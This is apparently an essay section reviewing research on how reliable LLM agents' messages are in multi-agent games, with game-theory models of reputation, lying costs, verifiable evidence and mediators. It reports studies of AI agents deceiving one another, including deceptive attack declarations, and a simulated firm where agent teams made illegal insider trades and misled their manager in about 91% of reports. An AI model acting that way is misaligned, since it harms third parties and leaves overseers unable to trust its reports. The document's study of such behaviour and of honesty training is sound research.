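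A partner that knew these habits could predict Llama's actions almost perfectly by expecting the opposite of what it said. The announcements would add very little, though, because an agent that orders the cheap dish every time is just as predictable if it says nothing. Announcements are informative only if they vary with the planned actions. Neither study measures whether they do, so a high rate of broken announcements doesn't show how much such a partner could have learned from them.

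### When different models share a group

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62 each. The gaps were wider when the Llama agent spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. In groups that combined Claude and GPT, the two models earned almost the same because both nearly always ordered the expensive dish.

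In the study's conference listing, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of "up to 5.00 points", the largest the diner's dilemma allows. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so an agent that orders the expensive dish always scores exactly 5 points more than one that orders the cheap dish. The average gap of 2.60 between Llama and Claude therefore means the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds while the Claude agents kept ordering the expensive one.

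The researchers attribute the gaps to how models read announcements. They think Llama treats "I will order cheap" as a commitment and responds in kind, whereas GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. This is plausible, but two results count against it. All-Llama groups ordered the cheap dish even when everyone had announced the expensive one, so Llama doesn't need a promise to order cheap. The single Llama agent's orders matched 55% of the Claude agents' announcements, while the Claude agents' orders matched 80% of Llama's announcements. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change only the announcements, as Lowe and colleagues recommend.

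The pattern also depends on the mix of agents in the group. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85.

Unequal payoffs don't always mean exploitation, as an even larger gap in the El Farol game shows. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 8.51 more per round than they did, although the paper's main text describes the gaps in this game as minimal. The Claude agent went to the bar while the Llama agents stayed at home. The Llama agents would have earned almost nothing without it too, so very little of its gain came at their expense.

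### Steadier play is a separate matter

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested whether talk makes agents more predictable from one round to the next. Pairs of small open-weight models played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, and in some games each agent could send one sentence before acting. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rate in each round and measured how far the actual rates differed from it. With messages, the rates stayed closer to the curve for most combinations of model and setting. For Qwen 2.5 7B in a neutral setting, the typical deviation fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

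*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, a follow-up from September 2026, counts how often each agent switches between its two actions. An average can hide these switches because they can cancel out across agents. The paper covers four games, including the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma above, each presented in six settings such as business or international relations. On average, agents switched after 63.8% of rounds without messages and after 18.9% with them. Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five.

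The rate without messages is high because some models switched actions mechanically. More than 90% of Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in a game where one action is always better. Messages seem to have stopped this switching.

This measure doesn't compare what agents say with what they do. An agent that promised to cooperate and then defected in all ten rounds would count as perfectly steady. Messages raised cooperation and average payoffs in all four games, so the agents weren't just settling into mutual defection. But messages reduced switching by 46 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate isn't credible in a single round, and by 39 in the stag hunt, where a promise is at least self-committing. If the effect came from credible promises, we would expect a larger reduction in the stag hunt.

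### Betrayal, restricted messages and declared attacks

The response to a broken announcement also matters. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a stag hunt in which each gets 10 if all four hunt stag. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and one that hunts stag gets nothing unless all the others do too. Each agent broadcasts one word before acting. In earlier work that the paper builds on, such a broadcast raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

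Aumann's objection doesn't apply with these payoffs, because an agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by saying it will hunt stag. Trusting the others is still risky, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that all three of them will do so is above 30%. If they decide independently, that requires a chance of about 67% for each.

The researchers then scripted one agent to say "stag" and hunt hare in all five rounds. In the first round, 98% of the other agents hunted stag. After seeing the betrayal, 43% did so in the second round, and 38% still did in the last, although the scripted agent made success impossible. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents never hunted stag again after the first betrayal, whereas Qwen and Llama agents usually kept trying. The Mixtral and DeepSeek agents earned 2.42 per round, and the Qwen and Llama agents earned 0.45.

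GPT-4o reacted inconsistently, giving up in every game in two sets of four-agent games but in fewer than half of the games with five and six agents. The scripted betrayer also resembles a faulty or hijacked agent more than one with its own goal, because it gained nothing by lying.

In another part of the study, no agent was scripted to betray, but agents could see only some of the messages. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

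| Messages each agent could see | Agents told about the arrangement | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's (which saw all) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents were suspicious of what they couldn't see, since hiding messages did little harm when agents weren't told about it. But the prompts in the last column also left out the number of players. With those prompts, cooperation rose from 70% to 100% even when every agent could see everything, so this omission or other changes in wording probably explain part of the difference. The fall from 70% to 5% or less among agents who knew the arrangement is better evidence that disclosing a restriction can undermine trust.

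Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied agents that build up industry and armies, draw on a shared natural environment, and can declare whom they will attack next. Some agents made deceptive declarations even without permission to lie. Permission increased bluffing and diversion more than outright backstabbing. Declarations reduced the risk of extinction but didn't stop the attacks, so announcements can be useful to a group even when some are false.

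### Game, model or prompt

In the same-model groups, the rate of broken announcements varied more with the game than with the model. Across the 18 rates, one for each model in each game, differences between the games' averages account for about 35% of the variance, and differences between the models' averages for about 16%. The remaining half comes from particular combinations, such as Llama's honesty about fishing and its false announcements in the El Farol game. The comparison is rough because it covers only three models and six games, and adding others could change these shares a good deal.

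Theory explains part of the differences between games. On average, agents broke 59% of their announcements in the two games where cooperative promises aren't credible and 43% in the other four. The weakest-link game, where a false promise of high effort gains nothing, had by far the lowest rate of broken announcements. The El Farol game had the second highest, even though agents there can make promises that all of them would want to keep.

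How much messages reduce switching depends much more on the model than on the game. Among the four models, the reduction was 83 percentage points for Qwen but only 8 for Falcon. The averages for the four games were all between 39 and 52 points.

The prompt's effect is the least well measured, but it may be just as large. Without messages, the error in Lorè and Heydari's curves for Qwen ranged from 0.04 when they described the game as teamwork to 0.41 when they described it as business. Shi and colleagues told every agent in both of their studies to maximize its outcome. In the repeated games, they also stressed in the final prompt that the choice was private and determined the agent's "real payoff". No group received a prompt that described announcements as promises.

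The researchers suggest testing whether models still read announcements differently when the prompt explains what an announcement means. That explanation might have little effect, since telling the agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated office never to lie hardly changed how often they made false claims. But those claims were about facts the agents couldn't change, whereas an agent can make its own announcement true by acting on it.

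## What makes reports more reliable

In cheap talk, the sender faces no direct penalty for a false report and the receiver can't check it, which limits how much the receiver can learn. Some remedies penalize false reports or give the receiver evidence it can check. Others change who passes the messages on or what the agents want.

### Reputation

When the same agents meet again, a false report can reduce the sender's later influence. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver that is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by what the sender does. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations it gains by using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

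Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the forecasting agent is a friend, which always tells the truth. Otherwise it is an enemy, which gains whatever the purchasing agent loses, and vice versa. Acting on a true report earns the purchasing agent 1 in the first week and 5 in the second. Acting on a false report loses the same amount, and ignoring a report earns nothing. The purchasing agent learns the true demand after each week.

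An enemy that lies in the first week gains 1, but nobody believes it in the second. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1 and then gains 5 by lying, so it waits. The first report is useful to the purchasing agent but reveals nothing about the sender's motives, because a friend and an enemy would both have sent it. When the larger order comes up, the chance that the sender is an enemy is still 40%.

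If the purchasing agent starts with 40% trust, it will act in the second week only if a true report first raises that trust. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth in the first week with probability 2/3. A true report then raises trust to 50%, and the purchasing agent acts on the second report 40% of the time.

Raising the stakes slowly gives some protection. If the second week were worth only 1.5, an enemy would gain 0.5 by waiting and 1 by lying at once, so it would lie at once and expose itself over a small order. If the stakes grow at a steady rate and the purchasing agent keeps acting on the reports, an enemy gains more by waiting than by lying at once only when the stakes more than double each week, however long it waits. An agent that partly shares the purchasing agent's goals loses less by telling the truth, so a smaller increase would be enough to make it wait. *Starting small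 to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related game in which either the sender or the receiver controls the stakes.

A reputation is useful only if the receiver eventually learns the truth and can tell that it is dealing with the same sender. Identifying the sender is hard with software, because an owner can restart an agent under a new name or run a different model under the old name.

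Rewarding an agent for a record of accurate reports can also make its reports less informative. Suppose demand is high in nine weeks out of ten and the forecasting agent's data is right 70% of the time. Even when the data indicates low demand, there is a 79% chance that demand is high. An agent that wants its reports to be right will therefore say "high" every week, and the purchasing agent will learn nothing from them.

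Public records carry a different risk. In an extension of the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a sender can give up some of its payoff to send a reassuring message. Occasionally, the message and what both sides did next leak to later agents. A leaked success can lead to permanent peace, but after a leaked failure, receivers may stop cooperating for good. Senders then have no reason to cooperate and no chance to improve the record. Both outcomes are possible however small the chance of a leak. A shared rating system for AI agents would probably need to let old failures expire.

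### Penalties for false reports

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost may come from random audits, from the effort of falsifying a report, or from an aversion to lying. In the standard version with squared costs, a sender that reports the number m in state s has a loss of

(a − s − b)² + k(m − s)²

where k is the strength of the penalty. At k = 1, misstating the state by some amount costs the sender as much as an action that misses its ideal by that amount.

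Senders still exaggerate. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, a sender in state 0.40 reports about 0.52, and the receiver, which expects the exaggeration, chooses 0.40. A slightly higher report would bring the action closer to the sender's ideal, but the larger penalty would cancel the gain. A truthful report of 0.40 would mislead the receiver, which would infer a state of about 0.28.

As the state rises, the exaggeration approaches b/k until the reports reach the top of the scale. Senders in the highest states have no room to exaggerate, so they all send the same top message. Kartik shows that no penalty, however strong, eliminates this entirely. The table applies his equilibrium to a bias of 0.12.

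| Penalty, k | Report in state 0.40 | States that share the top message | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | "high" | Above 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | Above 0.56 | 0.0070 | 0.0443 |
| 1 | 0.52 | Above 0.83 | 0.0004 | 0.0269 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Above 0.95 | 0.00001 | 0.0179 |

With any of the three penalties, the receiver learns every state below the shared group exactly. Even the weakest penalty removes 80% of the receiver's loss under cheap talk, and the sender is also better off, even after subtracting the penalties for its exaggerations. An auditor that checks one report in twenty could impose the weakest penalty by fining the sender five times the squared error.

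The reports are informative only to a receiver that knows about the exaggeration. At k = 0.25, a new receiver that took "0.79" literally would overshoot by 0.39. Changing the penalty also changes what the numbers mean, so receivers have to relearn how to interpret them.

It also matters what the penalty is for. Eilat and Neeman (2023) distinguish penalties for literally false statements from penalties for deception, which depends on what the receiver expects. A fine for false statements punishes a sender for exaggerating even when everyone recognizes the exaggeration, but it misses the true but misleading excuses that many of the office agents gave in Taraz and colleagues' simulation. A fine for deception would cover those excuses, but whoever imposed it would need to know what the receiver believed.

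*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* makes the stronger claim that tiny differences in cost are enough to restore some information. In its model of conflict, every sender prefers a peaceful receiver, so free messages convey nothing. The preprint then supposes that a dovish message costs slightly less for a normal sender whose past experience was reassuring than for an alarmed or bad one. Only the reassured sender sends it, and the receiver responds with a chance of peace small enough that imitating the message isn't worth the cost. With a first-strike gain of 0.5, a 60% chance that the receiver is normal and a cost of 0.03 for the alarmed sender, the chance of peace is 10%.

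The argument seems to have a gap. If the receiver chooses peace only 10% of the time, the reassured sender does better by attacking. Given a loss of 1 when only the other side attacks, the sender expects −0.8 from peace and 0.05 from attacking. A receiver that anticipated this would never choose peace. For the message to work, the receiver would have to choose peace at least two thirds of the time, and deterring imitators would then take a much larger cost than 0.03. A difference in costs can separate good senders from bad ones only if it exceeds what the bad ones gain by being believed.

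### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge

*Signaling Games* (2007) describes a person who may not show all her diplomas but who, we can reasonably assume, hasn't forged the ones she shows. An AI agent could similarly attach a signed sales record to its report. Kartik traces the study of such evidence to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose the shop needs 20, 50 or 80 crates, each equally likely, and the forecasting agent wants the largest possible order whatever the need. Cheap talk would convey nothing. If the agent can show the sales record or stay silent, however, the purchasing agent can work out the need:

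1. If the agent never showed the record, silence would lead to an order of 50, the average. When the need is 80, it therefore gains by showing the record.
2. Silence now means that the need is 20 or 50, so the purchasing agent responds to it with 35. When the need is 50, the agent now gains by showing the record too.
3. Silence is left with only one meaning, a need of 20, and the purchasing agent orders 20.

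This reasoning, known as *unravelling*, makes silence as informative as evidence. It works only if the purchasing agent knows that the record exists and which way the sender wants to mislead it. A receiver that ordered 50 whenever it saw no record would order too much every time the need was 20.

A sender can more easily withhold a record if the receiver doesn't know whether the record exists. Suppose the sales system fails to produce a record half the time, and the purchasing agent can't tell when. The forecasting agent still shows the record when the need is 50 or 80, but withholds it when the need is 20. The purchasing agent orders 42.5 crates whenever it receives no record. A log of which agent has opened which file would show it when a record was being withheld, without revealing what the file contains.

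Checks can help even if they cover only part of a report. In the standard game with a bias of 0.12, a receiver that can verify only whether the state is above 0.5 has a loss of 0.0208, compared with 0.0352 under the most informative cheap talk alone. Letting the sender add cheap talk within each half reduces the loss only to 0.0196, because most of each half remains a single interval that is too short to divide further.

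When the receiver checks some claims, the sender may exaggerate the ones it can't check instead, as language models did in Mahmud and colleagues' tournaments. A receiver that checks a few claims and then trusts the whole report may therefore be worse informed than it thinks.

### Go-betweens that add noise

Passing messages through an unreliable channel can make them more informative. With a bias of 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium in the standard game, and the receiver's loss is 0.0833. In a noisy version, the sender reports "low" or "high" to a go-between, which always passes on "low" but changes one "high" in ten to "low".

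In equilibrium, the sender says "low" when the state is below 1/6 and "high" otherwise. The receiver knows that a third of the "low" messages it gets were sent as "high", so it responds to "low" with 0.25 instead of the 0.083 it would choose if it trusted them all. It responds to "high" with 0.583. A sender in state 1/6 wants 0.417, halfway between the two responses, so it does equally well with either report. In lower states, the sender does better with "low". The receiver's loss falls to 0.0625, a quarter less than under babbling.

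The noise helps because it makes an honest "low" less damaging to the sender. If the two agents had the same goal, the noise would only lose information. It helps only if the go-between sticks to its rule. A go-between that wanted to help the receiver would be tempted to pass on every "high" it got, and the sender would then have no reason to say "low". A developer can hard-code the rule, but must also stop the agents from contacting each other directly.

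### Go-betweens that hold back context

A go-between may also know things that affect what the agents are willing to report. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models an AI assistant that relays reports between two employees and has a project forecast neither has seen. The study is theoretical, its reporters are people rather than AI agents, and a human assistant could follow the same rules.

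Two managers must each raise or cut output, depending on local conditions that only that manager can see. The company wants changes as large as the forecast. A keen manager wants a change one unit larger and a cautious one wants a change one unit smaller, but neither manager knows which type the other is. Each puts a weight of 0.8 on reaching their own ideal change and 0.2 on matching the other's change. Because each manager responds only slightly to the other's report, each would like the other to think their ideal change is six times as large as it really is.

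Suppose the assistant reveals a forecast of 1.35. A cautious manager's ideal change is then 0.35, but the manager wants the colleague to believe it is 2.1. The colleague will believe it is 0.35 if the manager claims to be cautious and 2.35 if the manager claims to be keen. Since 2.35 is closer to 2.1, the cautious manager claims to be keen. If the forecast is 1.1, the ideal change is 0.1 and the manager wants the colleague to believe it is 0.6. The colleague will now believe either 0.1 or 2.1, and 0.1 is closer to 0.6, so the manager tells the truth. The cautious manager does better by lying when the forecast exceeds 1.2.

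If the forecast can be anything from 1.01 to 1.35, the company's best policy is to have the assistant announce it exactly unless it falls between about 1.10 and 1.30, and in that case reveal only that range. The average forecast within the range is 1.2, so reporting truthfully is still just worthwhile for the managers, even when the actual forecast is 1.25. The company gives up some precision about the forecast to get better reports from the managers.

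The gain is small in the cases Sinchaisri and Wang calculated. With forecasts from 1 to 2 and a weight of 0.3 on the gap, revealing the forecast reduces the company's loss by 3.3% compared with letting the managers talk without it. Choosing the best range to blur reduces the loss by another 0.07%, and letting the assistant choose what to forward reduces it by about 0.02% more. The gains are larger when the forecast can be low enough that a cautious manager wants the opposite of the change the company wants. In one such case, withholding part of the forecast improves the company's result by 4.9% over full disclosure but increases the managers' average loss by 3.7%.

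Once the weight on the gap exceeds about 0.41, the company prefers the managers to share local conditions but not their preferences, because each manager who knew the other's private goal would adjust to it too much. *Information Design for Adaptive Organizations* (Tamura, 2025) finds a similar limit on sharing for a centre that only sends information out. The centre should always share the average of the local conditions, but when it benefits equally from coordination between any two agents, it should share less detail as coordination becomes more important.

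Sharing information only after people report can keep their reports truthful when making the information less precise does not. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the assistant will reveal only whether it is above or below 1. If the managers learn before reporting that it is below 1, a cautious manager expects to want the opposite change to the one the company wants, and gains by misreporting local conditions. If the managers have to report first, the cautious manager would gain from the same lie if the forecast turned out low but lose three times as much if it turned out high, and so reports truthfully. An orchestrator could likewise collect AI agents' reports before sharing its own information.

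### Bringing rewards closer together

The most direct way to make reports more reliable is to reduce the conflict between the agents' goals. If the owner changed the scores so that the forecasting agent wanted five extra crates instead of ten, the most informative equilibrium would have three intervals instead of two, and the purchasing agent's expected loss would fall by 48%. In Alonso and colleagues' model, when the need for coordination is 1, cutting the own-goal weight from 1 to 0.6 reduces the variance left after a horizontal report from 18% to 6%, and after a vertical report from 10% to 4%.

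In Cao and colleagues' bargaining experiments, trained networks' messages revealed private values mainly when the networks shared rewards, which is some evidence that shared goals make reports more reliable. An owner can change the score a language model is told to pursue by rewriting its prompt, but the model may also pursue goals it picked up elsewhere. Agents that work for different people must keep some separate goals, because each owner wants an agent that puts her interests first.

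Shared goals within a team also don't protect people outside it. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment firm in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and a third decides on the trade and reports to a manager. The agents receive a tip about a secret merger, which they cannot legally trade on. They were not prompted to use or hide the tip, and they had no rival goals.

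Teams made the illegal trade in 68% of runs, compared with 35% for a single agent doing the whole job. After making the trade, both teams and single agents misled the manager in their report about 91% of the time. Working in teams therefore led to more false reports mainly by making the trade more common. Aligning agents' rewards may improve what they tell each other without making their reports to anyone else more reliable.

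### Training agents not to deceive

Asking for honesty in the prompt made little difference in the tests on biased advisers and office agents. Onyame and colleagues instead fine-tuned seven open-weight models on general examples of honest behavior, such as admitting to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading.

They then added a method called PACT, in which a larger model writes responses to more honesty prompts. At each point in a response, a smaller model that has already had honesty training assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the larger model learns to match those probabilities. Because the larger model trains on its own responses, it gets corrections in the situations its own behaviour leads to.

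The table shows how often agents made the trade, hid the reason in their report, and kept up the deception when the manager asked about it directly. The percentages are shares of all runs.

| Training | Single agents | Teams | Teams under existential pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31% | 62% | 87% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning and PACT | 6% | 15% | 28% |

These are large reductions, and the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about three percentage points. PACT didn't beat fine-tuning in every setting. For one small model working in sequential teams with a high risk of detection, persistent deception rose from 12% to 14%.

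The rates fell mainly because fine-tuning stopped teams from doing something they would want to hide. After fine-tuning, teams made the illegal trade in 37% of runs and concealed its basis in 32%, so about 86% of the teams that traded still misled the manager, down only slightly from 91%. Preventing such acts is valuable, but it wouldn't help with a forecasting agent that has done nothing wrong and wants a larger order.

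The study also measures reports to a human manager in one fictional firm, and another language model judged which reports were deceptive. All seven models date from early 2025 or before. To test how much the training improves reports between agents, researchers could give the trained models private goals and have them report to another agent that depends on their information. They would need to count omissions as well as false statements, because an agent that learns not to lie may withhold information instead.

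### Recording why an agent changed its mind

Penalties and reputations work only if someone can trace a bad decision to the report that caused it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agents keep their working beliefs in an explicit record. They use "belief" to mean a claim that the agent stores and acts on, without assuming that a language model believes things as people do.

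Under this design, the purchasing agent would list a claim such as "demand is 50" as a possible update, with its source and supporting evidence, before accepting it. A component called the Cognitive Firewall would then limit or reject the update if the evidence was weak and the message relied on manipulative cues. If the agent accepted the claim, the record would show which later decisions depended on it.

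A record of the evidence behind each update would be particularly useful when several agents repeat the same claim. Three agents that all say "50" may look like three sources, even if two of them copied the third. Li and colleagues call this manufactured consensus, and tracing the record could expose it.

This proposal is untested, and its designers expect problems with false alarms and scaling. It also can't verify a fact that only the sender has observed. If the forecasting agent misreports the sales data, the purchasing agent's record will accurately document a false belief. The record becomes useful for judging the sender once somebody learns the true demand.

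### Warning agents not to trust each other

Warning an agent that its partner may be lying helps if the warning describes how the partner distorts its reports. A vague warning can do more harm than the lies if it leads the agent to ignore the reports altogether. At the largest bias that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested, a receiver that ignored the language models' inflated reports would lose about six times as much as one that took them literally. A receiver that knew to subtract the bias would lose almost nothing.

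When agents need each other to act, a small loss of trust can also end cooperation. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, hunting stag requires about 67% confidence in each partner. A warning that lowered this confidence from 80% to 60% would make all four agents hunt hare, even if they had all sincerely announced "stag".

In their experiment, cooperation nearly vanished in groups that knew each agent could see only some of the messages. The prompts disclosed this restriction but didn't tell agents to distrust anyone, so a direct warning might have a different effect. Suspicion did help agents against the scripted betrayer, but those agents had seen the betrayal themselves. A general warning makes agents just as suspicious of partners that would have kept their word.
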